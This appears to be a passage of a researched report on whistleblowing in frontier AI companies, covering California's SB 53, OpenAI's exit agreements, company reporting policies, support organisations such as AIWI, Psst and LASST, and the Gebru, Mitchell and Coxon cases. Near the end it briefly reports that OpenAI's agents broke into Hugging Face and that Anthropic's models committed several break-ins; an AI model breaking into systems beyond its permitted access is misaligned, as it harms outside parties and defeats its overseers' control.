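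California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making contracts that prevent covered safety staff from making the reports it protects. The state's general whistleblower statute bars employers from adopting policies that stop any employee from reporting suspected lawbreaking to the government.

Many employees don't know about these limits. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found in March 2026 that broad non-disclosure agreements discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable. Bullock and Arnold think courts might well refuse to enforce such an agreement against a genuine whistleblower, but the threat of a lawsuit could still deter her.

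Sayidali and colleagues therefore want Congress to copy Rule 21F-17 for AI. Grassley's bill would make a silencing clause unenforceable but would not penalise a company for writing one. Adding a penalty would have little effect on honest companies, and it would give the others a reason to remove the clause before an employee has to decide whether to risk a lawsuit.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign agreements with very broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity. The terms would have indefinitely barred former staff from criticising the company. The news site Vox, which broke the story, reported that people who signed could not even acknowledge that the agreement existed, which helps explain why few outsiders had heard of it.

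Daniel Kokotajlo resigned that spring because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly in building artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as a human). He refused to sign the silence agreement, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million, and so he was free to describe what the company had asked of him.

After Vox published its first report on 17 May, Sam Altman said the provision had "genuinely embarrassed" him, that he had not known about it, and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel former employees' shares or block their sale. Executives sign many documents they haven't read closely, so the signature doesn't prove he knew about the provision. But the documents show that the threat was part of the company's formal equity rules, not just a mistake in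 its exit paperwork.

OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. It also released former employees from their non-disparagement promises, except where the company had made the same promise in return. Altman said recent exit documents no longer contained the equity provision. In early June, Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* reported that it was still unclear whether the provision remained in force for some employees.

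The affair also led insiders to complain to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements seemed to require staff to ask permission before going to regulators. The complaint became public in July 2024, and OpenAI replied that it had never tried to bar such reports. If the insiders read the agreements correctly, OpenAI probably broke Rule 21F-17, even if it would have granted permission every time. The Information has since reported that the company removed its exit policy. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action, but it normally investigates in private, so outsiders can't tell whether it found the complaint unconvincing or is still examining it.

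The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that grades AI companies on safety, surveyed them for *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). OpenAI replied that it no longer used non-disparagement clauses except in mutual agreements, which also bind the company. A dismissed executive might accept such a clause as part of a settlement, so OpenAI can still pay people not to criticise it if they agree.

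Ordinary confidentiality terms also remain. In its policy summary, OpenAI (2026) forbids current and former employees from revealing trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures. Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI's promise didn't change the law that let it propose the exit agreements, so another developer could propose similar ones. SB 53 now limits such contracts in California, but only where they block protected reports.

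### The Right to Warn letter

Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former AI employees published the Right to Warn letter in June 2024, six of them anonymously. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed it. The letter asked companies to accept four principles. Companies should not forbid criticism about risks or use equity to punish it. They should give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They should support open criticism, as long as it doesn't expose trade secrets. And they should not retaliate against someone who publishes confidential information about a risk after other routes have failed.

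No frontier developer appears to have adopted all four. Anthropic has gone furthest in giving up agreements that forbid criticism. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), it publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024. It also said in its response to the institute's survey that none of its agreements could deter safety disclosures. Google DeepMind said that its clauses limit only public disclosure. By contrast, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticised Meta in July for "active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement".

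Several companies accept anonymous reports, but none appears to offer a way to reach the independent experts described in the letter. OpenAI's recent agreements with evaluators also don't give staff a way to speak to Apollo Research without the company's knowledge.

Outsiders cannot easily judge whether a company supports open criticism. Hundreds of OpenAI employees felt able to endorse the petition on pacing, but Korbak's account of frightened former colleagues suggests the dismissals may have made employees less willing to speak openly.

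OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in the survey that they broadly protect disclosure to outsiders when internal channels fail, and the question gave regulators, journalists and civil-society groups as examples. xAI said it protected only reports to a competent regulator. OpenAI qualified its answer with a note that mentioned only government agencies, and its policy lists "media leaks" as misconduct. Yet the institute gave OpenAI full marks for protecting public disclosure, a score that employees would be unwise to rely on.

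### Company policies compared

The table combines policies that companies had published by January 2026 with their answers to the late 2025 survey. Meta didn't take part in the survey, so its column relies on its code of conduct and the institute's assessment of it.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Yes | Only for breaches of its safety framework | Code of conduct only | Code of conduct only | No |
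| Who may report | Staff, contractors and others providing services | Staff, board members and apparently research partners | Current and former staff, contractors, suppliers and research partners | Employees; other coverage unclear | Unclear |
| Anonymity | Yes, with two-way contact | Yes, through an outside provider's software | Yes, with technical safeguards | Yes, with two-way contact | Yes, but with no specified safeguards |
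| Who handles reports | Compliance team, with subject experts | Responsible Scaling Officer | Board committee, legal and human resources staff | Unclear | Compliance or legal department |
| Access to the board | Compliance may refer a safety concern | Reports about the officer go to the president | Staff may report to a board member | Unclear | No board route listed |
| Outside contact | Authorities; the public only in limited cases under EU law | Says it broadly protects this | Says it broadly protects this | No stated protection for going public | Regulators only |

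Google said in its survey response that it had a public whistleblowing policy, and cited its code of conduct. The Future of Life Institute disagreed in *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), because the code only outlines the channels and the more detailed internal policies remain private. Meta's code refers to a separate whistleblower policy that the public can't find.

OpenAI has the fullest public policy. OpenAI (2026) lets people report through an "Integrity Line" and says it can't use the line's technical data to identify an anonymous reporter. The company aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and give an update within 30 days. In cases such as retaliation or harassment, it may contact the employee again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

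The policy treats AI safety concerns less formally. The compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. It may then close the matter or refer it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this isn't a formal investigation, and the policy sets no deadlines for it. An employee who reports a dangerous model can expect to hear only when the review has ended, rather than getting an update within a month as they could expect after reporting a colleague's expenses fraud.

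The policy is also relevant to the dismissals of autumn 2026. Its examples of misconduct include "using non-approved communication channels", which gives some support to OpenAI's claim that its rules on apps such as Signal were clear. But the policy doesn't list the channels OpenAI had approved or show whether managers enforced the rule.

Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that this policy covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's framework for managing severe risks, while other policies, not yet public, cover other concerns. Reports went to Jared Kaplan, then the Responsible Scaling Officer, who as a co-founder could act quickly but was hardly independent of the company.

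Employees also can't use this channel to report a breach of a commitment if Anthropic has removed that commitment from the framework. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index criticised Anthropic for weakening, in the framework's third version, its commitment to pause development.

### The publication campaign and independent scores

In July 2025, AIWI began a campaign, with more than 35 signatories, to persuade companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. On its page *AI Companies*, AIWI asks each company for a policy that outsiders can assess and, ideally, regular figures on how many reports it receives, what it does about them and how many whistleblowers suffer retaliation. AIWI argues that publishing these policies gives away no competitive advantage, because they describe procedures rather than technology.

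One AI company, which AIWI's founder Karl Koch declined to name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter. OpenAI had published its policy in October 2024, and Anthropic published its own during the campaign. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published theirs by January 2026. Anthropic has promised to monitor its system and once gave METR informal information about how the system was used, but no frontier developer appears to publish regular results. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54 per cent published statistics on their cases.

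Publishing reporting policies would help employees too. In AIWI's interviews, which it doesn't claim are representative, many current and former insiders didn't know about their company's reporting system or didn't understand it. At least one former insider said managers automatically learned who had taken part in training on the system. An employee who fears her manager will notice her interest could read a published policy at home.

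The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Google 4.9 out of 10, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. The differences among the top three are too small to matter. All three scored between 7 and 9 for the AI safety problems that employees may report, but only 1 to 3 for their investigations. None of the five companies earned a point for a right of appeal or for checking for retaliation in the year after an investigation.

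These scores partly reflect what companies disclosed and how the institute interpreted it. For example, Google said in the survey that it acknowledged reports within seven days, but it received no points for this. The scores also predate OpenAI's new policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the revision significantly or partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving them. AIWI still criticised the policy for not providing appeals, leaving the compliance team's independence unclear and omitting several commitments that match SB 53's requirements, including monthly updates to whistleblowers.

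By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute considered the quality of Meta's policy "reasonable", but said the company undermined it by suppressing dissent. In the same index, Anthropic received a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. These grades cover each company's structure as well as its treatment of whistleblowers.

### Reporting inside or outside

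A company with a good internal channel can act on a report faster than any regulator. If a tester finds on Monday that a safeguard doesn't work, a senior manager can postpone Tuesday's launch. Internal investigators can also examine unreleased models and confidential logs without the employee having to take anything out of the building. Companies have reason to want such a channel, since they would rather learn of a problem from an employee than from a newspaper.

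AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports faced fewer government fines and serious lawsuits, and the amounts involved were smaller. The reporting channels may have helped, but it may also be that well-run companies encourage reports and break fewer laws.

The main objection to company reporting channels is that the accused company chooses the investigators, holds the evidence and decides what to do. The National Whistleblower Center, a non-profit led by the lawyer Stephen Kohn, advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers, who must act in the company's interest. OpenAI has given its compliance team a larger role since 2024, which reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, because the team still works for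 OpenAI. A promise not to retaliate may also have little legal force if the employment contract lets the company dismiss staff at will.

AIWI reports that 95 per cent of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. This is weaker evidence against internal reporting than it seems, because about three-quarters of SEC award recipients had also reported internally first, and employers can't easily punish someone for a confidential SEC report they never discover. Internal reporting still clearly carries a risk, and AIWI recommends seeing an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern.

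An internal report may be the quickest way to fix a danger that senior managers don't know about. If they have knowingly accepted the risk, OpenAI's process may only confirm that the right people made the decision. A covered employee in California can tell her manager and the Attorney General on the same day, and SB 53 protects both reports. If she also suspects that the company has deceived investors, she should write to the SEC before she uses the company's hotline, or she may lose Dodd-Frank's protection.

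## How support organisations take on a case

An employee often needs a lawyer's advice on whether to tell her manager, the Attorney General or the SEC first, and several non-profit organisations give that advice for free. Some also pay other lawyers, arrange counselling or deal with journalists. But these organisations are small, and most also campaign on the issues their clients raise.

AI staff can turn to at least six support organisations. AIWI helps insiders assess a concern and refers them to lawyers. It began in early 2024 as OAISIS and is now a project of the German support group Whistleblower-Netzwerk. Psst serves mainly technology workers and US government staff. It took its first submissions on the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration in January 2025, as the journalism magazine CJR (2025) reported. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), founded in 2024 by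 the litigator Tyler Whitmer, runs a legal defence fund for AI safety whistleblowers.

The other three are older and work across many industries. Journalists, whistleblowers and lawyers founded the Signals Network in 2017, according to The Signals Network (2025). Whistleblower Aid, a non-profit law firm also founded in 2017, represented Frances Haugen when she disclosed Facebook's internal documents in 2021. The Government Accountability Project dates from 1977, and AIWI refers insiders to it.

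### First contact

Suppose a software engineer at a frontier developer in San Francisco learns that her company cut short its safety tests before a launch. Looking for help on her work laptop would be risky because her employer may monitor it. Citing public reports, AIWI says OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff emails, documents and Slack messages, and used it to work out which employees had seen information that later appeared in the press.

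LASST asks people without a lawyer to write from a new encrypted email account, and never from a work device or network. Psst warns that a personal phone with a workplace app may also be unsafe. AIWI takes questions through a form that people reach with Tor, a browser that hides their internet address.

The organisations ask for different things in the first message. According to AIWI's *LASST*, an applicant should send the fund only a very general description of her situation, a way to reply and times when she can talk. She should leave out anything that might breach her duty of confidentiality. Psst invites insiders to deposit non-public information straight away in encrypted form. The engineer would lose little by starting with a general description, because she can hand over details once a lawyer has told her which ones she can legally share.

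### Eligibility and legal advice

LASST's fund accepts current and former employees, contractors and other insiders with a legal problem in the United States, without requiring proof of financial need. It may also help relatives or journalists who support a whistleblower, but it considers their financial need. Psst asks whether the information matters to the public, and usually refers someone with a toxic manager to an ordinary employment lawyer. AIWI says none of the funds it lists will support anyone who obtained information by hacking.

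These rules fit a classic whistleblower better than a researcher who loses her job over her findings or her outside contacts. If Tomek Korbak applied to a whistleblower fund, he could cite his internal warnings about METR's access, but a colleague who had only discussed research with an outsider might have nothing similar to cite.

LASST, Psst and the Signals Network all offer free consultations before any disclosure, and the client can remain anonymous at first. Conversations with their lawyers are privileged, so an opponent in a lawsuit normally cannot force either side to reveal them. Psst aims to reply and set up a meeting within five days, and gives a contact on the Signal app for urgent cases.

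SB 53 probably doesn't cover the engineer, so a lawyer would look for a breach of law she could report under California's general whistleblower statute. In *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants*, AIWI recommends approaching one organisation at a time unless the case is urgent, so that fewer people know about it.

### Assessing the concern

The engineer may not know whether the shortened tests are dangerous or just unusual. AIWI and one of the former OpenAI employees who spoke out in 2024 built Third Opinion for this problem. The service lets insiders ask independent experts a question without giving confidential details or naming their employer.

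AIWI illustrates the service with a fictional employee called Tom, who wants to know whether a company should publish the results of its capability tests. He submits his question, writes down his login details and checks back two days later. In an anonymous call, the team helps him make the question more precise, such as by asking when companies should withhold results and what leading laboratories have done before. Tom suggests two researchers to consult, and the team knows of a third. AIWI then approaches the experts confidentially and passes on their answers.

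This works well for general questions like Tom's. An expert who cannot see the engineer's test results can explain good practice, but cannot tell her whether this particular model is safe. A detailed question might also reveal which company she works for, since few companies train frontier models and experts often know people who work at them.

Someone whose question can't be answered without confidential evidence would do better to ask it through a lawyer. AIWI notes that a lawyer can consult technical experts under privilege, and LASST's fund can pay for the experts. Someone who sends a question directly to Third Opinion relies on anonymity rather than privilege.

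### Recipients, publicity and counselling

Psst's lawyers may help a client file a report with a regulator, talk to Congress or work with a journalist. Some clients publish a first-person account through Psst, while others stay anonymous and let a reporter investigate. Psst says the client makes every decision and can withdraw at any time. It also helps people already talking to a journalist, because a reporter cannot ethically give a source legal advice or look after their security.

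Neither California statute protects a disclosure to the press, so a sensible adviser would usually suggest that the engineer report to the Attorney General first, even if she plans to go public later.

The Signals Network helped 79 people in 2025, and 78 of them remained anonymous, according to its *Impact Report 2025* (2026). The organisation also offers psychological support and helps people find jobs, fellowships or business opportunities afterwards. Psst provides similar help. LASST deals only with legal problems but can refer clients elsewhere for other help.

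### Paying for a case

AIWI estimates that legal fees in a retaliation case commonly run from $20,000 to $200,000. A lawyer may take a strong securities or government fraud case for a share of the money recovered, typically 15 to 30 per cent. There is no such money to share when an employee reports a dangerous but lawful model, so grants are more important in AI than in finance.

AIWI's comparison of the three funds, last changed in November 2025, lists what each can cover:

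| | LASST | Psst | The Signals Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the case | United States | Worldwide | Worldwide |
| Outside lawyers | Yes | Limited | Yes |
| Court and other legal costs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Living expenses during the case | No | Yes | Yes, but not long term |
| Mental health care | No | Yes | Yes |
| Security | No | Yes | Yes |
| Media training and career support | No | Yes | Yes |

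A "yes" means only that a fund can pay, because each fund decides case by case which applicants to accept and how much to give. AIWI lists no standard grant sizes. Psst says it is still raising money for a longer-term legal defence fund. LASST can pay costs in advance but prefers to pay after the client has incurred them, so the client may need to find a lawyer who is willing to wait to be paid.

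It is also unclear whether LASST's fund still takes new cases. The civic technology directory civictech.guide marked it "Inactive", without giving a reason, in an entry titled *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund* and last modified on 3 April 2026. But AIWI still listed the fund in July and explained how to apply. LASST's donation page, *Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST)*, was also live in April, and LASST does not appear to have announced a closure.

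The directory contains errors, such as naming Psst as the parent organisation of AIWI's guide to grants, *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants* (2026). Its "Inactive" label is therefore only weak evidence that the fund has closed, but AIWI's listing could be out of date. Anyone who needs the money should ask LASST directly and contact another fund if it doesn't reply quickly.

### Psst's matching safe

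Psst also runs a matching safe, which holds a confidential report until another person reports the same organisation or problem. Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed an earlier version of this idea in their 2012 law review article, *Information Escrows*. In their proposal, a victim of sexual harassment could leave an allegation with a trusted intermediary, who would forward it only after others had accused the same person, so that nobody would have to accuse a powerful person alone. The non-profit Callisto later built a similar system for reporting sexual assault on American campuses.

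Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab (ASML) helped adapt the idea for Psst. In the design ASML describes, a person submits a report and the system checks that she is an insider. It then stores the report in encrypted form and unlocks it only when enough other people have reported the same subject at the same company.

The first version relies more on trust. Depositors state their company and area of work, which stay unencrypted so that Psst's legal team can look for matches. The team also holds the key to the reports. Depositors can ask to speak to a lawyer immediately or only after a match. If they choose to wait, Psst says its lawyers open the reports only when they find a match, and then contact each person separately. Neither person learns who the other is unless both agree.

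Jennifer Gibson, one of Psst's founders, told TIME that she wants to automate the matching "so that even I don't see it unless there's a match". Psst has since advertised for a contractor to build a version that processes reports in protected hardware. This would reduce the need to trust Psst's lawyers, but a manager could still deposit a false concern and ask for contact only after a match. He would pass any check that depositors are insiders, and if Psst called him, he would learn that someone else in his department had used the safe.

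A match requires at least two reports, so it is much more likely when many people have seen the problem. Suppose that each witness has a 5 per cent chance of depositing a report, whatever the others do. With 40 witnesses, there is a 60 per cent chance of a match, a 27 per cent chance that exactly one person deposits a report and a 13 per cent chance that nobody does. With 10 witnesses, the chance of a match is only 9 per cent.

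Someone who has already made a deposit will care more about the chance that at least one colleague joins her. On the same assumptions, that chance is 86 per cent with 40 witnesses and 37 per cent with 10. For a team of 10 to have a 60 per cent chance of a match, each member would need to deposit with a probability of about 19 per cent, nearly four times the probability assumed above.

Colleagues probably do not decide independently, because they hear the same news and fear the same managers. Suppose that half the time everyone is too frightened to deposit, and half the time each person has a 10 per cent chance of doing so. Each person's average chance is still 5 per cent, but the chance of a match falls to 46 per cent with 40 witnesses and rises to 13 per cent with 10. Colleagues might also agree to deposit together, which would make a match certain, or each might leave it to the others.

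Safety teams at AI companies are often small, and only a few members may have seen a particular test result, so they would be unwise to rely on the safe to find an ally, especially if a launch is days away. A deposit is not a report to any of the recipients that SB 53 lists, and the time limits for legal claims keep running while the deposit is held. The engineer should therefore ask for immediate advice when she makes her deposit.

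Few people have used the safe so far. Gibson told the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) that Psst received about 100 requests for support in its first year, including 55 deposits in a trial version. Spread across technology companies and the US government, 55 deposits would produce few matches unless they came from the same places. Psst does not appear to have published the number of matches. But a single deposit can still lead to further action. Attaullah Baig, WhatsApp's former head of security, made a deposit and later sued Meta, alleging that it had ignored serious security flaws.

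### What insiders know about their options

Surveys of AI staff suggest that many don't know where to get help, though none gives a reliable figure for the industry. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, summarised AIWI's first survey of employees at frontier developers in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. Most respondents didn't know whether their company had an internal whistleblowing policy, and over 90 per cent couldn't name a single support organisation. About half doubted they could tell whether something they saw was a serious cause for concern.

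Labenz gives the survey results as percentages, without the number of respondents. All respondents lacked confidence that regulators would understand their concerns, and all wanted companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. These unanimous answers suggest that the group was small or like-minded, so the survey is better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are.

AIWI has since designed a second survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI can take part anonymously and skip any question. To exclude impostors, AIWI recruits through channels it can verify, asks questions that only insiders should be able to answer and checks for contradictory responses. AIWI had published no results by June 2026. The survey will still depend on volunteers, who may be unusually worried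 or unusually trusting. AIWI promises not to collect metadata but says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, and this inconsistency may put off cautious employees.

In a survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing firm, 82 per cent of AI workers said they had kept quiet in a meeting about a concern because raising it felt professionally risky (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*). Asked why, 42 per cent mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 per cent fear of losing equity. But the question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so someone who kept quiet about an exaggerated marketing claim would count. The figure therefore doesn't show that four in five frontier researchers have hidden a danger.

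Many people outside AI are also unaware of whistleblower programmes. The law firm Outten & Golden, which represents whistleblowers and so has an interest in the subject, commissioned a survey of more than 1,000 Americans. Over 40 per cent said they didn't know about government programmes that offer whistleblowers confidentiality, protection and rewards (*National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point*, 2026). AI insiders might know more about government programmes than the public does and still be unable to name Psst.

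### Too few lawyers

These organisations might struggle to help if more insiders learned about them. The Signals Network received 151 requests in 2024 and directly supported 40 people, about one for every four requests. In 2025, according to its *2025 in focus*, it received 556 requests and supported 79 people, about one for every seven. Many of the other requests may have needed only a referral or fallen outside its remit, but demand grew faster than its capacity.

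Money was short as well. In mid-2025 the organisation said it had recently considered cutting its whistleblower programme, team and fund, before new and existing donors gave more (*289% increase in 2025!*, 2025). The MacArthur Foundation has since awarded it $600,000 over three years for general operations (MacArthur Foundation, *The Signals Network*). That is $200,000 a year, about as much as one expensive retaliation case can cost. The Signals Network saves money by working with volunteer lawyers and other partners, who gave free help to over 70 per cent of its clients in 2024.

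Psst is even smaller. Its *About US* lists two founders, a staff attorney, a community manager and a law student on a summer fellowship. Its year-long legal fellows must find their own funding. Gibson and the staff attorney both came from the Signals Network's whistleblower programme. New organisations add little capacity if they recruit the same few specialists.

Even fewer lawyers understand both employment law and frontier AI. AIWI acknowledges that most support organisations lack AI expertise of their own, but says they can bring in its experts. This is reasonable for most cases, because a lawyer needs to understand the danger well enough to explain it but doesn't need to measure it. However, consulting experts takes time, and a lawyer who doesn't know what to ask them may miss the strongest part of a case.

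The help an organisation can give also depends on where the case is. LASST's fund cannot help a Google DeepMind researcher in London with a British dispute. Psst works internationally, but its two lawyers are licensed in California, New York and Washington, D.C., so it would have to find her a British lawyer through its network.

### Helpers who also campaign

Many of the people who help AI whistleblowers also want to change how governments regulate AI. Eleven days after news of OpenAI's dismissals broke, Psst's co-founder Amber Scorah and AIWI's Karl Koch published *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) in *Fortune* with Alex Turner. They accused OpenAI of policing its safety staff but not its own behaviour. AIWI also lobbies AI companies and is building a coalition against federal laws that would override state AI rules. According to Legal 500, the Government Accountability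 Project is one of the groups that endorse Grassley's bill.

Donors may have similar interests. Labenz, who gives modest sums to AIWI, tested GPT-4 before its release and lost his place in OpenAI's testing programme after he took his concerns to the board. LASST campaigns to reduce catastrophic risks from AI and biotechnology, and its fund can pay for lawsuits meant to have a wider effect. An organisation with such aims might prefer a public case when its client would be better off with a quiet settlement. An employee who thinks AI development should go faster may also hesitate to contact it, even if she has good evidence of danger.

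AIWI describes itself as independent and says it doesn't use its survey to rank companies. Psst calls itself non-partisan and stresses the client's control. These are their own assurances, but lawyers have a professional duty to put their clients' interests first, and special rules apply when someone else pays them. The Signals Network has kept 78 of 79 clients anonymous, which is better evidence than any promise because an organisation that pushed clients to go public for its own purposes would probably not have done that. Psst and LASST have published no comparable figures.

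Campaigning may also attract legal trouble. OpenAI, for example, has subpoenaed non-profits that criticised it. Psst says it would fight any attempt to make it hand over deposits, but it cannot guarantee that a court would side with it.

### Lost income

None of the organisations can replace a frontier researcher's salary and shares. The MacArthur Foundation's entire three-year grant would cover little more than one year's pay for the median engineer at Anthropic. The funds offer only living expenses during a case.

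Even a client who wins may need help long after the case ends. According to AIWI, Lukasz Krupski won two cases after reporting safety problems at Tesla and received about £10,000, but he was still unemployed when AIWI published his story in 2026. Career support would help someone in his position more than further legal advice, but it depends on employers willing to hire a known whistleblower. An AI researcher with savings and rare skills has better prospects, particularly if she talked to a lawyer before giving up her shares.

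## What public attention changes and what it costs

Support organisations can take only a few cases, but almost anyone can sign an open letter, share a story or write to a legislator. Public attention has changed company policies, as when OpenAI withdrew its threat to former employees' equity within days of press reports in 2024. It has rarely got anyone's job back, and most of the harm it causes falls on the employee rather than on her supporters.

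### How attention puts pressure on a company

Frontier developers compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom could easily work elsewhere. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that companies fear their staff will come to see them as the villains, making it harder to keep and hire people. His example is a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated privately in 2026, which would have overridden many state AI laws. After critics attacked the draft online, Anthropic promised to rewrite that part. Wiblin thinks the promised changes still leave out the most important power, a state's ability to halt a dangerous model. He wants more campaigns like this, but his example doesn't show whether Anthropic was worried about its staff or about its reputation in Congress.

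Legislators can also summon executives and question them in public. Publicity may protect an employee who still has her job, because people who know she reported a danger will notice if her employer demotes her a month later. Beri and Baker suggest this is one reason some whistleblowers choose not to be anonymous.

Colleagues may all object to a decision and still keep quiet because none of them knows what the others think. In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their employers to refuse Pentagon demands on autonomous weapons and surveillance of US citizens, which Anthropic had already refused. They wrote that the Pentagon's strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). The organisers verified every signature but let people sign anonymously. Engadget counted more than 450, about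 half of them anonymous. The letter showed employees where their colleagues stood, but OpenAI still made its own agreement with the Pentagon. Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, resigned over that agreement on 7 March.

### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Gebru and Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 they and several colleagues wrote a paper with outside academics on the risks of large language models, including their environmental cost. According to AIWI, Gebru's manager had approved the paper before executives blocked its publication. Google told its employees to take their names off the paper, and its head of AI, Jeff Dean, questioned the quality of the research.

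Google and Gebru disagree about how she left the company on 2 December 2020. Google says she threatened to resign unless it met certain conditions, and that it accepted her resignation. Gebru says she never resigned and that Google fired her.

An open letter that called the affair "unprecedented research censorship" and asked for a public inquiry quickly gathered about 7,000 signatures. Thousands of them came from Google employees, according to VentureBeat. Gebru's team asked Google to reinstate her and to keep Samy Bengio as the team's manager. Members of Congress, including Senator Cory Booker, sent their concerns to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Individual members can't compel a company to respond, although AIWI calls this a "formal inquiry from US Congress". The Alphabet Workers Union, which Google employees announced in January 2021, named Gebru's dismissal among its reasons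 for forming.

Google then locked Mitchell out of her work account for five weeks and fired her in February 2021. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Shadowproof, a left-wing news site, presents her dismissal as retaliation for sending Google's press office a document that questioned the company's account of Gebru's departure. Mitchell may have broken a security rule and still have been fired for defending Gebru. Google dismissed her less than three months after the first petition, when it could be certain of bad publicity, so attention made the second dismissal more visible but didn't prevent it.

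On 2 March the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, which published the disputed paper that week, suspended Google's sponsorship. A staff group called Google Walkout for Change asked other conferences to do the same, and to reject papers that corporate lawyers had edited. It also urged universities to refuse Google's money and recruits to refuse its jobs. Losing one sponsorship probably embarrassed Google more than it hurt the company financially. The boycott's effect on recruitment is hard to judge, because companies seldom reveal how many candidates turn them down or why.

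Google reorganised ten research teams and put Ethical AI under a vice-president, Marian Croak, who reported to Dean. It also said it would double its employee-retention staff and involve human resources specialists in sensitive departures. A spokesperson said the changes to diversity policy weren't a response to any particular team. That is hard to believe of the rule on sensitive departures, since after Gebru left, Pichai had written to all staff about better "de-escalation". The reorganisation may have had several causes.

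The team had asked for none of this. Google reinstated neither woman, and Bengio no longer managed the team. AIWI counts the new responsible AI unit as an effect of the case, but the technology newsletter Platformer says companies commonly reorganise to get rid of teams whose members speak out. Two days before she lost her job, Gebru had asked on Twitter whether anyone was working on whistleblower protection for AI ethics researchers. Google Walkout for Change called on Congress to provide such protection in March 2021, and Senator Grassley introduced his bill more than four years later. By then Gebru was running her own research institute and Mitchell was working at Hugging Face.

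### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 with a series of posts on X. He had spent about three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for a few months at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the posts had more than 115 million views by the next day.

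Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, though he kept shares in OpenAI. Unlike Gebru, he left by choice, and he didn't accuse Anthropic of any particular breach. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he expected that pressure to race would lead it to "cut corners", a danger that Anthropic openly discusses.

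This may be why current employees felt able to support him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team (alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), wrote that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 per cent and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, as Fortune (2026) reported. His colleague Samuel Marks also posted in support. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at 70 per cent without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, so Anthropic employees who supported Coxon were agreeing with fears Amodei had already stated, which takes less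 courage than saying that he has broken a promise.

Four days after the resignation, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. Coxon may have contributed to this, but AI companies were already under pressure. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, which KJZZ says contributed to Coxon's resignation, and Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in by its models the week he left. The break-ins could explain both the resignation and the companies' promises.

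There is clearer evidence that Coxon attracted legislators' attention. Julie Menin, speaker of the New York City Council, asked him to testify on 5 October, and he told the council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on its current path. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sent representatives after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. SpaceX's AI unit did not attend, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce a subpoena. One of her bills would give whistleblowers a share of any fines that AI companies paid because of their reports.

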